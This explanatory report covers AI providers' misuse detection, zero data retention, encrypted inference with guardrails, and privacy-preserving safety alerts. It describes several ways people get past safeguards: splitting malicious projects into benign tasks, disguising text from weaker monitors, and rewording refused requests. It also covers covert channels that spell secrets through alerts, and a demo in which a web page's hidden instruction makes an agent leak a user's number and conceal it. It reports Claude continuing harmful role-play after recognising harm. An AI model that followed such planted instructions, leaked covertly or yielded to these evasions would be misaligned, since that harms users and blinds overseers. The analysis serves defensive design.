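A smaller case from Iran shows more directly what happens when a user divides up the work. The user had free accounts under 16 organizations and was building malware and fake login pages to use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. When the user broke the project into harmless-looking web development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions, the safeguards worked less consistently. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those sessions, so the size of the difference is unknown.

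In other cases each task really was ordinary. An employee of a Moscow design bureau asked Claude to find suppliers, draft requests for quotes and prepare tender documents. The goods were for Russian customers, including the government and the defense industry. Briefings for the employee's director, also written with Claude, described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. As with the worksheet requests in OpenAI's threat report, the purpose of the requests was explained in another part of the record.

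Sometimes the requests contain very little evidence of misuse. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps, and in two weeks in April 2026 these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. The fraud was in advertising real people and charging users to keep the conversation going, neither of which was visible in any single exchange.

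The problem is harder in biology, because the same experiment can help make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons program that employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. If such a scientist used Claude today, a provider could not tell the program's purpose even from a complete and honest record of their requests. In two cases from 2026, researchers in state-supported programs worked on venoms and toxins that could have medical uses, largely without interference from Anthropic's classifier. The company had designed the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, and says that no classifier can reliably identify intent in work this technical. It concludes that the safest way to offer such capabilities is to verify who the users are.

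### How providers found these cases

Threat reports would be better evidence about monitoring if they always explained what first raised suspicion. Anthropic does so for only some of its cases:

| Operation | What started the investigation | What Anthropic then learned from users' activity |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | A tip from outside investigators | The operator told Claude to work political talking points into news stories |
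| Political posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI | The operator ordered posts in batches of 50 and wanted them to look spontaneous |
| Virus research through an unauthorized platform | A real-time classifier blocked a grant application | The platform served dozens of researchers in regions where Anthropic offers no service |
| Research associated with adversarial state institutions | A search of 30 days of activity | There were roughly 35 separate research efforts |
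| Espionage against roughly 50 organizations | Not stated | Several lines of work shared tools and saved notes |

Of the nine influence operations in the September report, two came to light through tips and seven through Anthropic's own detections or investigations. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those seven began with a live alarm and how many with a search of stored conversations, so the report doesn't show what share of cases it would have missed without retention. Once the investigations had begun, they relied heavily on stored text. Anthropic could describe an operator's instructions, internal briefings and mistakes only because it still had the conversations.

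The virus research case is the most informative about ZDR because it involved both kinds of monitoring. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more harmful. As far as Anthropic could tell, the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, so the real-time check worked. But Anthropic investigated further because it was worried about the subject and a link to a military institute.

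It found that the request would normally have come through a platform that used a ZDR service to hide its customers' text. The platform's developers, however, did their own work through accounts without ZDR, where they described their customers and built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped to take down the networks that the platform used. The operator was back within days, and the platform's customers continued to reach Claude through companies with ZDR.

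One alarm from a real-time check was enough to start an investigation, but Anthropic learned most about the platform from the records it could read. If the developers had used ZDR for everything, the company would probably have known about a blocked grant application and little else.

Anthropic chose cases that were notable and new, and it had caught all of them. The report also supports data retention, a policy the company was defending at the time, by naming it as one of the requirements for safe access to advanced biological capabilities. The cases are good evidence that some misuse is spread over many requests, but they don't show how common it is or how much of it any provider misses.

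A provider may also discover an operation too late to stop it. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished platform runs on the service's own computers with other models, so the ban did not affect it.

### When the monitor understands less than the model

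In the examples so far, the monitor could at least interpret the words of the request. Because a monitor has to check every request, a provider usually wants it to be cheaper and faster than the model it protects. It may therefore be less capable, and a user may be able to disguise a request so that the model can interpret it but the monitor can't. Published tests have found such requests.

The provider has the text of these requests, with no encryption on its side, and may keep it for as long as it likes. But the stored copy is no more useful than the original until a more capable model or a person looks at it again.

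*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that there are limits to how far a provider can solve this by building better filters. The proof applies to a filter that reads each prompt and decides whether to pass it to the model. Its designers may test the model as often as they like beforehand, but in use the filter doesn't have full access to the model's weights and must run much faster than the model. It must also accept nearly all innocent prompts, since otherwise it could reject everything.

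Their main theorem says, informally, that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts there exist

- a second source of prompts, about as fast as the first, and
- a model that the second source's prompts can cause to produce harmful output,

such that no filter of this kind can tell the two sources apart.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but take a set amount of computing to solve, and using more computers in parallel doesn't speed up the solution. Rivest and two colleagues introduced them in 1996. The main proof uses a version based on repeated squaring modulo a product of two large primes, which has no known shortcut without factoring that product. The assumption is therefore related to the one behind RSA signatures. Researchers have since proposed time-lock puzzles based on lattice problems, which may remain secure even if factoring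 becomes easy.

If the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. This result requires only that one-way functions exist, which is an assumption behind most of cryptography. Letting the filter rewrite suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them doesn't remove the problem.

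Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that check the model's answers. For every model, there could be a second one that runs about as fast and whose answers are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers. This matters only where harm is hard to judge from the text, because a filter can block an answer it easily recognizes as dangerous. They give the example of a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients.

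These theorems prove only that troublesome models exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, and the proof does not show that the filters on Claude or ChatGPT fail, or how often. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones, citing a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain that stole over $60 million through a flaw once considered theoretical. Providers therefore have good reason not to promise that an external filter will catch everything, but this does not justify removing one that catches most of the misuse people actually attempt.

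The main theorem does not rule out a filter with as much computing time as the model. Running one on every request could double the cost of the service, and someone would still have to verify that the filter was trustworthy. But a provider that stores requests can run a slow check later, on only the accounts that seem suspicious. With ZDR, a provider has to finish the check before it discards the text.

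The theorems also don't rule out monitors that examine the model's internal workings, or a model that judges requests for itself. Ball and colleagues favor putting judgment inside the model, because a model that understands a request well enough to carry it out is also able to refuse it. Current models don't always refuse when they should. In a few of the dating-app conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including harm to users who had mentioned serious illness or acute distress, but kept playing the part. In another case, Claude refused to write a report for Chinese security officials on suppressing unrest. When the user reworded the request, Claude gave guidance that named ten private citizens as targets.

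## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Several researchers point out that hiding requests from a service's provider also hides misuse. Ma and colleagues, whose system splits a prompt between two servers, warn that more efficient private inference may complicate monitoring and abuse prevention. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue more strongly in *HE-Guardrail* that, under homomorphic encryption, the confidentiality that protects honest users also lets malicious users send prompts the server can neither inspect nor block. Liao and colleagues combine blind signatures with language models to hide who is asking, not what they ask.

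Comparing such a service with the RSA blinding attack leads to a bolder claim, that disguising a request is enough to have it served. The argument has five premises:

1. The service acts on a request it cannot read.
2. The requester can disguise the request and undo the disguise in the result.
3. Acting on the disguised request gives the disguised form of the wanted result.
4. That result is worth as much as one obtained openly.
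5. Nothing inside the operation checks the content.

The conclusion is that the service does what it would refuse to do openly. All five premises are true of plain RSA. Other systems satisfy some of them and not others:

| Case | 1. Cannot read | 2. Disguise and undo | 3. Disguise carries through | 4. Equal worth | 5. No check inside | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RSA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
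| RSA, signer hashes | Yes, if blinded | Disguise only | No | No | Yes | No |
| Chaum's cash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, there is nothing to refuse |
| Homomorphic inference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly | The provider decides | Only where the model and any added rule fail to refuse |
| TEE without a check | The company can't, the program can | Yes | No, the program decrypts first | Yes | Yes, apart from the model's training | Only where the model fails to refuse |
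| TEE with a check | The company can't, the program can | Yes | No, the program decrypts first | Yes | No | Only where the model and the check both fail |
| ZDR | No | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | No | Not for a single request |
| Disguised text | The monitor can't, the model can | Yes | No, the model decodes it | Usually | Partly | Only where the monitor and the model both fail |

### Testing the premises

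Hashing defeats the blinding attack by making premise 3 false. It works even though the signer still checks nothing about the content.

An AI provider can't copy this fix, because private inference depends on premise 3. If running the model on an encrypted prompt didn't produce the encrypted answer, the service would be useless to honest customers too. A provider that wants to keep the service and still refuse some requests has to make premise 5 false instead.

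Chaum's cash satisfies all five premises, but the conclusion is false because the bank would have signed any serial number. The argument therefore also needs the premise that some requests should be refused. This premise is false when a bank gives each key a single meaning, but it is true of a general-purpose AI model, because people can ask the same model for a recipe or for malware.

Premise 1 is harder to assess for AI services, because "the service" can mean the company, the model or the software that monitors the model. In RSA blind signing, neither the signing program nor its owner can read the blinded message. In a TEE, the program can read the prompt but the company can't. With disguised text, the company has the text and the model can interpret it, but the monitor can't. In the last two cases, some part of the service recovers the content of the request and is also in a position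 to judge it.

An AI server that staff cannot access may still check the data it processes. Mithril Security's *how we achieve zero trust* describes a server from which the company removed all administrator access, leaving it "blind to data sent to the service". Such a server could run a classifier alongside the model or run none, and staff would see equally little either way. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI combines this kind of privacy with checks in one package for businesses, made up of the private inference it is testing and its Private Safety Processing.

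A service with no separate check still has the model's training to refuse harmful requests. That training is in the weights, which work the same way whether or not the data is encrypted. When Min and colleagues ran an encrypted version of Meta's Llama 3 with no other protection and sent it prompts designed to overcome its training, the model gave harmful answers to 11% of them on average. So premise 5 is never entirely true of a model trained to refuse, although 11% is far too high to rely on training alone.

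ZDR is a poor match for the blinding attack because a classifier still reads each request. The misuse that gets through is more like getting a signature on 65 by asking for signatures on 5 and 13. A signer that keeps records can refuse to sign 13 because it has already signed 5, but one that keeps none will sign both. Hashing would stop the RSA version, but nothing comparable stops a person from combining two AI answers.

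### The notary and the translator

A notary can stamp sealed envelopes perfectly without knowing what is in them, and knowing would not make him any better at it. The same is true of an RSA signer, which can raise 2034 to the power 2753 without knowing what message the number represents.

Unlike a blind signer, a translator has to understand what he is given. If someone hands him a ransom note, he will recognize it and can refuse to continue. Similarly, a language model can't summarize a contract or find a bug without processing what the text means, because an answer that didn't depend on the meaning of the question would be useless.

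Suppose the translator works for an agency, which stands for the AI provider. The agency can lose sight of the letters in several ways:

- The translator works in a locked room, and letters enter and leave in sealed envelopes. The agency reads nothing, but the translator reads everything, and the agency can tell him beforehand to decline ransom notes. This is a TEE.
- A supervisor reads each letter over the translator's shoulder, but by the next morning both have forgotten it. A customer who brings in a plan one page a day may get all of it translated. This is ZDR.
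- The letter is in a dialect that the translator knows and the supervisor doesn't. This is disguised text.

With homomorphic encryption, an AI service can process a customer's text without being able to read it. The service adds and multiplies encrypted numbers, and only the customer can decrypt the result. It performs the same operations whatever the text says. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes a system of this kind, in which the sequence of operations depends only on public values. The service knows as little about the text as a blind signer knows about the message it signs, but its output, unlike a signature, depends on what the text means. The provider also chooses the operations, so it can add some that return a refusal instead of, for example, a translated ransom note.

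The notary can't add such a page. The blinded number 2034 contains no information about the message, so no calculation on it could give different results for 65 and 1096.

An encrypted prompt does contain the message. With the secret key 101 from the earlier example of homomorphic encryption, 714 is an encrypted 1 and can't also be an encrypted 0. The server can't read the bit, but it can calculate with it and get an encrypted result that depends on it.

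The other forms of private inference also leave the service with enough information to apply a rule. Ma and colleagues' servers receive only masked numbers, but they hold shares of each mask, so together they can compute with the original numbers. In Huang and colleagues' proposed system, the TEE that adds the masks has the readable prompt.

### Refusing without knowing it

Min and colleagues show how to build a refusal rule into homomorphic inference. The server first computes a verdict g, which is 1 if the request is acceptable and 0 if it is harmful. It then returns

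Z = g · Y + (1 − g) · R

where Y is the model's answer and R is a standard refusal prepared in advance. If g is 1, the refusal drops out and the user gets the answer. If g is 0, the answer drops out and the user gets the refusal. The server does all of this on encrypted numbers, so it never learns which of the two it has sent.

The toy scheme with the key 101 can do the same. Let the answer be 1, encrypted as 714, and let 0 stand for the refusal, which reduces the formula to g · Y. If the request is harmful, g is 0, which the server might hold as 307. The server multiplies 714 by 307 and returns 219,198. The user divides by 101 and gets a remainder of 28, which is even and so means 0, the refusal. If the request is acceptable, g is 1, which the server might hold as 409. The product is then 292,026 and the remainder is 35, which is odd and so means 1, the answer. Without the key, the server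 can't tell which of 307 and 409 encrypts 0 and which encrypts 1.

The user can't skip the multiplication by g, because the server runs the program. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), for example, the user only encrypts the prompt and decrypts the result.

In a real system, the verdict g can be slightly off. The encryption that Min and colleagues use can't compare two numbers directly, so the server approximates the comparison with additions and multiplications, and g may come out as 0.01 instead of 0. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of four words, the answer is the first word and the refusal is the fourth. The user would decrypt the list (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99) and read the fourth word, but the 0.01 would reveal the word the server was supposed to withhold. The server therefore adds random noise whenever g is close to 0. The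 user might then receive (0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94), where the fourth word still has the largest number and the noise hides the trace of the first.

Min and colleagues tested three ways of computing the verdict. Llama Guard is a separate language model that reads the prompt and classifies it as safe or unsafe. JBShield looks at the numbers inside the main model and compares them with the patterns that harmful prompts usually produce. GradSafe works out how the main model's weights would have to change to make it comply, and compares that with the changes that unsafe prompts call for. The tests used 2,215 attacks of six kinds, with results averaged over the six, and 1,805 harmless prompts:

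| Guardrail | Attacks let through | Attacks that got a harmful answer | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 11.0% | None |
| Llama Guard | 38.7% | 7.1% | 33 |
| JBShield | 77.0% | 11.0% | 1 |
| GradSafe | 62.3% | 10.8% | 3 |

The encrypted guardrails gave the same verdicts as the unencrypted ones 99.7% of the time, but the guardrails themselves were weak. JBShield blocked nearly a quarter of the attacks without lowering the share that succeeded, so the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway. Llama Guard blocked more than 60% but reduced harmful answers by only about a third. All three guardrails let through at least 98.5% of the attacks that developed over several messages.

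Running the guardrails also took extra hardware. Llama Guard needed about 140 gigabytes more memory, on a second GPU. The server could avoid this by processing the two models together, but could then handle only eight requests at a time instead of sixteen. JBShield needed only about 5 gigabytes. None of the guardrails delayed the answer, because each verdict was ready before the model had finished writing.

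These results show that a service can refuse a request it can't read. But refusing is only part of what provider-side monitoring does. If the provider never learns the verdict, it can't ban someone who has sent a hundred harmful prompts, call in a human reviewer, or notice that attackers have found a prompt that works. It also can't tell when its rule has wrongly refused an honest user. An attacker can try again just by sending another request, so a rule that stops most attempts may only slow a patient attacker down.

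The provider might ask the user's app to decrypt the verdict and send it back, but a dishonest user could report that everything was fine. Sending back the verdict also puts honest users at risk. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* notes that attackers can recover the secret key of an approximate encryption scheme if they see decrypted results. The system it describes avoids this attack because the user returns nothing to the server. A user who sent back verdicts would need some other protection.

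In a TEE, the program can read its own verdict and send a safety signal to the provider, but the user has to trust it to send nothing more. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* accordingly lists abuse monitoring, hardware makers, and network operators among the things that users of these services still have to trust.

### What the result is worth

A signature obtained by blinding is identical to one obtained openly, and private inference gives the same or nearly the same answer as ordinary inference. Premise 4 is therefore true of both, but signatures and answers are valuable for different reasons.

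The signature 588 is valuable because only the holder of the private key could have made it. Bhardwaj explains that digital certificates link a public key to a person or organization, so a stranger can treat the signature as its owner's word. An AI answer doesn't normally need anyone's authority behind it. For example, a translated ransom note frightens the family and malware runs regardless of who or what produced them.

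Refusals therefore have different effects. If a signer refuses, the requester can't get that signature from anyone else, but someone refused by an AI provider may get the same answer from another model. A provider's refusal achieves most when the provider's model can do something that freely available models can't.

The damage also falls on different people. A signer who is tricked into signing a contract may have to honor it, so refusing to sign unread documents protects the signer as well as those who rely on the signature. When a model helps to write malware, the victims are mostly people who have no dealings with the provider. The signer can also limit the damage by canceling its key and warning everyone not to accept old signatures. A provider can close a user's account, but the user can still use the answers they already have.

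In one respect, a signature is more useful to a dishonest requester than a model's answer, because the requester can check it with the public key and know at once whether the attack worked. Someone who asks a model for help with something beyond their own knowledge may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake.

The difference narrows when an AI agent acts with someone's authority, for example by sending email from a company account or approving a payment. The recipient may then accept the agent's message as the company's word, much as a bank accepts a signature. OpenAI warns that an agent may also keep acting after being told to stop. A provider that can't see what such an agent does is more like a blind signer, although the authority at risk is usually the customer's, not the provider's.

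### Adapting the controls of blind signatures

Cryptographers made blind signing safe by limiting what a signature could do and how many a requester could get, and by letting the signer be sure of some things without reading the message. AI providers have counterparts to these controls, but none works as well as the original.

The closest counterpart to a key with one meaning is a service with limited capabilities. Suppose a private service reads an encrypted email and returns only "spam" or "not spam". Its provider has little reason to worry about what the emails say, just as Chaum's bank doesn't worry about serial numbers. The comparison gets weaker as the range of possible answers grows. A bank can make a key mean one dollar by declaring it, because shops and customers agree to treat the signatures that way. Declaring that a general-purpose model is only for summaries doesn't change what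 the model can write. To limit that, the provider would have to use a less capable model or restrict the form of the output. Even a narrow service can be useful for a bad purpose, as when the influence operation had ChatGPT format usernames for worksheets.

Rate limits correspond to the bank's count of signatures. Ma and colleagues recommend them for private inference, together with access controls that identify the customer, since a server can apply both without reading anything. But the bank's count also caps its losses, because a thousand one-dollar coins can cost it at most a thousand dollars. Limiting the number of AI answers doesn't cap the harm in the same way, since a thousand answers may all be harmless or a single one may do great damage. Rate limits are most useful against misuse that needs volume, such as spam.

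A customer can also use an AI service's answers to train another model, as Moonshot AI did with some of Claude's. That model can keep producing answers after the provider closes the customer's accounts, whereas blind signatures can't be used to produce more signatures.

Visible metadata on a token is like an AI provider's knowledge of what kind of customer sent a request. *Anonymous credentials* gives the example of a token marked for the New York Times website on 31 March 2026. The user chooses the mark and can't change it afterwards, and the website reads it before deciding whether to serve the user. An AI provider can similarly decide which customers may use a private service, for example by verifying that a customer is a hospital or a university laboratory.

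Verification gives the provider information about the customer, not the request. A real laboratory may have a dishonest employee or resell its access to people the provider doesn't know. A request is also less securely tied to a customer than a mark is to a token. Cryptography binds the mark to the token, but the provider usually attributes a request to a customer because it came with the right API key, which may have been stolen. Still, knowing the customer is particularly valuable in fields such as biology, where even the full text of a request may not reveal its purpose.

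Cut-and-choose, in which the bank opens a random sample, has no good counterpart, because prompts aren't disposable the way serial numbers are. If a provider opened a random half of a hospital's prompts, it would be reading real medical records, which is what the hospital bought the private service to prevent. Ma and colleagues suggest auditing outputs instead, at points where the system is meant to reveal the result anyway. This could work for a risk score that goes into an insurer's files, but not for a conversation that only the user will read.

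The most promising match is between a voter's proof that a blinded ballot names one of six candidates and an attested check of a prompt. In an attested check, a TEE runs a classifier on the prompt, and the hardware signs evidence of which classifier ran. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes running an open-source language model in a TEE for this purpose. The customer can then verify what the monitor is allowed to look for, and the provider can't secretly expand the search.

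A voter's proof shows that the ballot obeys the rule, except with negligible probability, while an attested check shows only that the classifier ran. Allen and colleagues make a similar distinction for programs that fetch data from the web. A trusted computer can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it was raining. Likewise, it can prove that Llama Guard classified a prompt as safe, but not that the prompt is safe. Llama Guard let through more than a third of the attacks that Min and colleagues tried.

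A better classifier would narrow this difference without removing it, because nobody has a definition of harmful use as exact as a list of six candidates. Allen and colleagues note that the program people write may not accurately reflect what they want, and attestation applies only after someone has written the program. Limits like those Ball and colleagues proved for fast external filters also remain, whether or not the filter runs in a TEE.

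Because classifiers make mistakes, someone has to hear appeals and correct the program. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access to customers' data. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. An election office can use the same rule until the list of candidates changes, but a provider has to update its classifier whenever people find a new way to misuse the model. Each update produces a different hash from the one customers have already checked.

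## Checking content without showing it to the provider

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a system that searches for misuse across many requests without letting the company's staff read them. Both systems are for business customers with zero data retention (ZDR), whose requests the providers had previously checked only one at a time. A program reads the text and, if it finds something worrying, sends a safety signal, which is a short alert without the text that triggered it. In November researchers at Acompany described a prototype called CORDE, which gives users a log of everything that leaves a protected system, including any safety signals.

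Customers of any such design need to know where the check runs, what leaves the protected area, who sees the flagged text, and how an outsider can verify the answers. Large US banks asked Anthropic similar questions. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Scott DePasquale, who heads a group that includes the banks' security chiefs, says eight of the group's members defined "who holds the data, who holds the keys", what automated review can access, and when a person may look.

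| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | CORDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the check run? | In OpenAI's automated systems | In automated systems run by Anthropic or a cloud company | In a TEE, if the provider adds a check |
| What leaves? | A category and severity, to OpenAI | A case file without prompts or responses, to the customer | Anything the software has first logged |
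| Who sees flagged text? | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer's security team | The user, and anyone the log names as a recipient |
| What can an outsider verify? | Who holds the storage or the keys | Who holds the storage and keys, and who opened the files | The code, the attestation evidence and the log |

### From request to alert

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August and published a white paper, *Private Safety Processing Overview*, on 22 September. The system is for eligible business customers and doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention (The Next Web, *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*).

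According to OpenAI, the system works as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and responses stay in storage that the customer controls. In August OpenAI was also developing a second option, in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls.
2. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
3. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives its category and severity, and the customer receives a fuller alert.
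4. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to take action. The customer can investigate using its own records, and can send OpenAI some of the text if it wants to appeal.

Anthropic opened the public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 23 November. Customers keep their prompts and responses in their own Amazon or Google cloud storage. Automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse. Anthropic's examples are attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and the theft of a customer's credentials. The system can also catch an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, for instance by breaking into a database its user never asked it to open.

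When the system finds something, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer's security team can download the case or feed it into the software it already uses for other alarms. Pogorelec reports that a case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look them up in its own storage. The team then reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*).

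When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the version that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment.

The two designs differ most in who receives the alert. OpenAI receives it and can act without the customer's agreement, whereas Anthropic sends its flags to the customer and leaves the investigation to them. In August, when Anthropic still required customers to let it keep their text, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said the two companies disagreed about evidence. In his account, Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI needed only the alert and wanted the customer to hold the case.

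Neither system is private inference. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a commentary from DeepLearning.AI, stresses that a company's systems may still be able to see text that its employees can't. Software the company wrote has to unlock and read the data, wherever it is stored. The new systems protect customers against a curious employee, but much less against a company that decides to change its software.

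### What fits in an alert

An alert that contains only a category and a severity reveals little about the prompt. If there are 8 categories and 4 severities, for example, an alert has 8 × 4 = 32 = 2^5 possible values, so it carries at most 5 bits of information. A prompt of 3,000 characters takes up about 24,000 bits, so nobody could reconstruct it from one alert.

Many alerts together can reveal more than one. With 32 possible values, each alert can encode any of the 26 letters of the alphabet, so a tampered checking program could spell out a 16-letter password in 16 alerts, each of which would look like an ordinary warning. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) discuss this weakness in connection with OpenAI's white paper in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, which introduces CORDE. They write that Private Safety Processing limits each review to a predefined, bounded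 signal, but that the total disclosed over repeated reviews remains an open issue.

A provider could limit the total by capping the number of alerts. Ten alerts a day would carry at most 50 bits, not counting what their timing reveals. But an attacker could then use up the day's allowance with ten crude requests and send the serious one afterwards.

The number of bits also doesn't measure how sensitive an alert is. Each alert comes with the customer's name and a time, and OpenAI could learn something important about a drug company's research from a single alert about biological weapons. If a provider added a ninth category for criticism of a government, the maximum would rise only from 5 bits to about 5.2, but the system would now be doing political surveillance.

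The protection therefore depends on what the categories are and who can change them. When the DeepLearning.AI commentary appeared, shortly before OpenAI's white paper, neither company had published its criteria for calling something "unsafe" or a "cyberattack". OpenAI describes its signal as narrowly defined, and Anthropic says EFS looks for serious misuse. Anthropic also promises not to train models or classifiers on the data. A customer can hold the companies to these promises by contract but can't confirm them from the alerts it receives, because the program could also search for other things and send those alerts to someone else.

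### Ten thousand false alerts

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alerts when misuse is rare. If 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, a check that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will raise 95 genuine alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be genuine.

Reviewers who can read the text can identify most of the false alerts. If they dismissed 99% of them and kept all the true ones, 95 real cases and about 100 false alerts would remain. A provider that sees only categories and severities has to choose between acting on alerts that are nearly all wrong and ignoring them. It could make the check less sensitive, but would then miss more real cases.

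Counting each customer's alerts helps identify an attacker. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 10,000 customers who send 1,000 each, and one of them sends all 100 harmful requests. That customer will have about 95 alerts. If false alerts are spread at random, about 6,300 customers will have at least one, but almost certainly no innocent customer will have ten or more.

In practice, false alerts are concentrated among certain customers. A security firm that tests its clients' networks will set off the same alarms as an attacker every working day, and counting alerts can't distinguish the two. An attacker who spreads the 100 requests over 100 stolen accounts will set off about one alert per account, the same as thousands of innocent customers. In both cases, someone has to read the requests or know a good deal about who sent them.

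Anthropic agrees that people are still useful here for confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, but it says these reviewers should work for the customer. They often already have clearance for confidential material, and they know things that Anthropic's reviewers would have to guess, such as whether the customer has hired someone to attack its network this week.

This arrangement gives customers more work. Gogia says that ZDR moves the burden of investigation without removing it, and that Private Safety Processing doesn't provide the kind of record a company would need to reconstruct an incident. A large bank can add a few alerts to the thousands its security team already handles, but a ten-person company may have nobody to read them. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays for storage and the reviewers' time.

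EFS customers can choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. For example, a company without a security team could keep its data in its own cloud and still let Anthropic's staff review what the system flags.

### The exception for child abuse images

OpenAI makes one exception to its rule that staff never see flagged content. US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images flagged as possible abuse for manual review and reporting, even for customers with ZDR.

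A report to the authorities is a serious accusation, and a reviewer can't confirm it from a safety signal that gives only a category and a severity. The image therefore has to leave the customer's control so that a person can look at it. The exception covers images that OpenAI's systems have flagged and doesn't give reviewers access to the rest of the customer's conversations.

According to OpenAI, other frontier model providers have the same duty to report. Anthropic's announcement of EFS doesn't explain how such an image would reach a reviewer when the customer holds the data and the keys. The cloud companies that run the safeguards for some of Anthropic's customers would also need a way to get such an image to a reviewer.

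The exception is easier to limit legally than a general power to inspect "harmful" content, because it rests on a specific duty to report. But it also shows that a system built to keep content from staff can be designed to send them some of it. A government could require providers to send other kinds of content the same way.

### How a customer could verify the design

Customers who control the storage can verify some of these claims. With EFS they set the access policies and keep audit logs, so they can see when Anthropic's software opens their files and can revoke its access. But an access log doesn't show whether the software only computed a category and a severity from the text or also copied it.

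Every prompt also passes through the provider's systems before it reaches the customer's storage. Anthropic says neither it nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. A customer cannot observe this from its own side.

Gogia thinks the architecture is feasible, because security companies have worked with indirect indicators for a generation, but sees verification as the hard part. According to the DeepLearning.AI commentary, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design as of early September.

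Remote attestation could provide some of the missing evidence by showing which program reads the text. Tetali argues that such tools give stronger guarantees than a policy alone. But outsiders also need to be able to inspect the program itself. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for running language models in TEEs, criticizes Google's Private AI Compute because outsiders can't inspect even a compiled version of it.

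### CORDE: a log of every disclosure

Shiina and colleagues assume that some information will have to leave a TEE. An AI agent can't search the web without sending a query to a search engine, and a provider can't respond to misuse it doesn't know about. Filters can limit what goes out, but they make mistakes. CORDE therefore lets the user see every disclosure afterwards.

The name stands for Confine-OR-Declare Enforcement. Anything derived from a user's data stays in the TEE unless the software first declares it, which means recording the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. A disclosure has three steps:

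1. The inference service, which runs the model and the agent in one TEE, sends the declaration to a ledger in a separate TEE.
2. The ledger adds the declaration to the user's log and confirms that it has done so.
3. The inference service sends the data to the recipient named in the declaration. If no confirmation arrives, it sends nothing.

A safety signal would go through the same steps. If a provider's classifier sent the alert "cyberattack, severity 3", the user could find that exact alert in the log. A program that used alerts to spell out a password would leave 16 strange entries in the log.

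Shiina and colleagues demonstrate the log with an agent that leaks a secret. A user tells the agent a confidential reference number and asks it not to share the number. Later the user asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains a hidden instruction to send the remembered number to another address and not mention it. The agent follows the instruction, then tells the user only that the café opens from 7 AM to 7 PM. CORDE doesn't prevent the leak, but the log contains the outgoing request, including the number.

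The log is useful only if the provider can't remove entries from it. The ledger numbers each user's declarations consecutively. When the user asks for the log, their app sends a fresh random value, and the ledger signs that value together with the number of the latest entry. If the latest entry is number 40, the app checks that it has received entries 1 to 40. The provider can refuse to deliver the log, but it can't pass off a shortened one as complete.

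The provider could cheat more subtly by running two ledgers, recording disclosures in one and showing users the other, which would be empty. Both would pass attestation because both would run the right software. CORDE prevents this by having each ledger create its own key pair inside its TEE. Before sending a prompt, the user's app checks which ledger's public key the inference service is tied to, and later it accepts only records signed by that ledger.

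### What CORDE assumes and what its test measured

CORDE's threat model is a provider that would like to read users' data but won't risk getting caught. It may alter the log, restore an old version or show users a different one, but only if this leaves no visible evidence and causes no error message. For example, a dishonest provider could declare an encrypted message that only it can read, so that the log would contain the message but the user wouldn't understand it. Shiina and colleagues assume the provider won't do this because the record would remain for others to examine.

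This assumption is reasonable for a large company with a reputation to protect. It is less convincing for a provider acting under a secret government order, or for an intruder who doesn't care what users later find out.

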